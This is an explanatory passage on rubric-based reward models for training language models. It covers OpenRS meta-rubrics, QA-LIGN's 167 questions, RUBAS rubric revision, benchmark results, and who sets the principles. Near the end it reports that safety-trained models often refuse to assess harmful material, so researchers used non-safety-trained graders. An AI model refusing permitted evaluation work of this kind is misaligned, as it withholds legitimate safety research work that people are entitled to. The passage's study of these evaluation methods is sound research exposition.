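A developer can also fix the instructions for writing rubrics rather than the criteria themselves. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls these instructions a meta-rubric. The meta-rubric specifies how a judge should write criteria, which ones to prioritize, how to weight them and which failures are non-negotiable. One part applies to every request, and others cover domains such as programming or creative writing.

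The method, OpenRS, writes new criteria for every pair of responses. The judge first identifies how the two differ, then uses the meta-rubric to turn the differences into weighted criteria. It compares the responses on each criterion, giving a score from −2 to 2, and a program computes the weighted average of the scores.

Suppose one letter to the landlord is threatening and another is firm but lawful. The threat is an obvious difference, so the judge should write a criterion about it, and the meta-rubric can specify that threats are never acceptable. If both letters contain the same threat, the judge will write criteria about the ways the letters differ, and none of them will cover the threat.

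Requirements that code can check, such as a word limit, remain separate. Developers can use them as gates or add them to the reward. In training, the researchers added $\gamma$ for each requirement met and subtracted $\gamma$ for each one missed. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a response that missed a word limit would score one point lower than if it had met it. The comparison scale is four points wide, so a response that was better in other ways could still make up the difference.

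*QA-LIGN* and OpenRS both start from general principles but turn them into criteria at different stages. *QA-LIGN* writes its criteria once, as 167 questions, before training, so people can review them all. In OpenRS, people can review the meta-rubric in advance but not the criteria, which don't exist until the judge sees two responses.

Jia and colleagues measured each part's contribution by how often the judge agreed with known preferences. One test, RewardBench v2, covers chat, reasoning, safety and other areas, and the second uses Chinese conversations.

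| Version of OpenRS | RewardBench v2 | Chinese preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Without first listing the differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Criteria written from the instruction alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Original meta-rubric, before refinement | 85.4 | 74.6 |

Using the original meta-rubric hurt performance slightly more than writing criteria without seeing the responses, so the quality of the general principles mattered about as much as fitting the criteria to the responses. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B as judge, OpenRS still scored 88.5% on the safety part of RewardBench v2. The 71.4% for checklists comes from an older version of the test, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the OpenRS result suggests that criteria written for each case need not be weak on safety if general principles guide them.

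The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, also used OpenRS to train an in-house model. The model averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 when trained with a conventional reward model. More than two thirds of that gain came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4, while the score on another fell by a point. None of the five benchmarks measures harmful compliance, so there is no direct evidence that treating some failures as non-negotiable in the meta-rubric made the trained model safer.

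### Who decides

Users have a strong claim to decide matters that mainly affect them, such as length, tone and level of detail. If a user wants a blunt four-line message, a developer has little reason to insist on a warm one. That claim is much weaker when the response affects someone else. If a landlord asks for a letter threatening a tenant, for example, he can decide how long it should be, but the tenant has had no chance to object to the threat.

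In practice, developers and the people they hire decide most of these questions. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already agreed on a content policy, and don't cover how they should reach that agreement. Their method enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one.

Jia and colleagues start from principles written by experts. A language model then proposes changes to the general principles, and a search keeps the versions that agree best with human preferences on about 2,000 pairs of responses. The annotators who labelled those pairs therefore influence the principles, and a principle that protects a small group could disappear if it rarely affects the annotators' choices. For principles specific to individual domains, experts review and approve the proposed changes before they take effect.

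Models write most of the detailed criteria. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini drafted the questions in *QA-LIGN*, and the researchers edited them lightly. For *RUBAS*, people revised a sample of rubrics and compared them with the model-written versions. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, and the researchers suggest the revisions mainly corrected criteria that were too permissive or too vague. A developer who can get only a little human review might therefore use it on the safety items.

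The choice of judge also affects how the criteria are applied. Dineen and colleagues used a model without safety training to apply their harmlessness questions, because safety-trained models often refuse to assess harmful material. Mu and colleagues likewise used a grader trained only for helpfulness, which identified forbidden content more precisely. Both teams therefore judged another model's safety with a model that would comply with many harmful requests.
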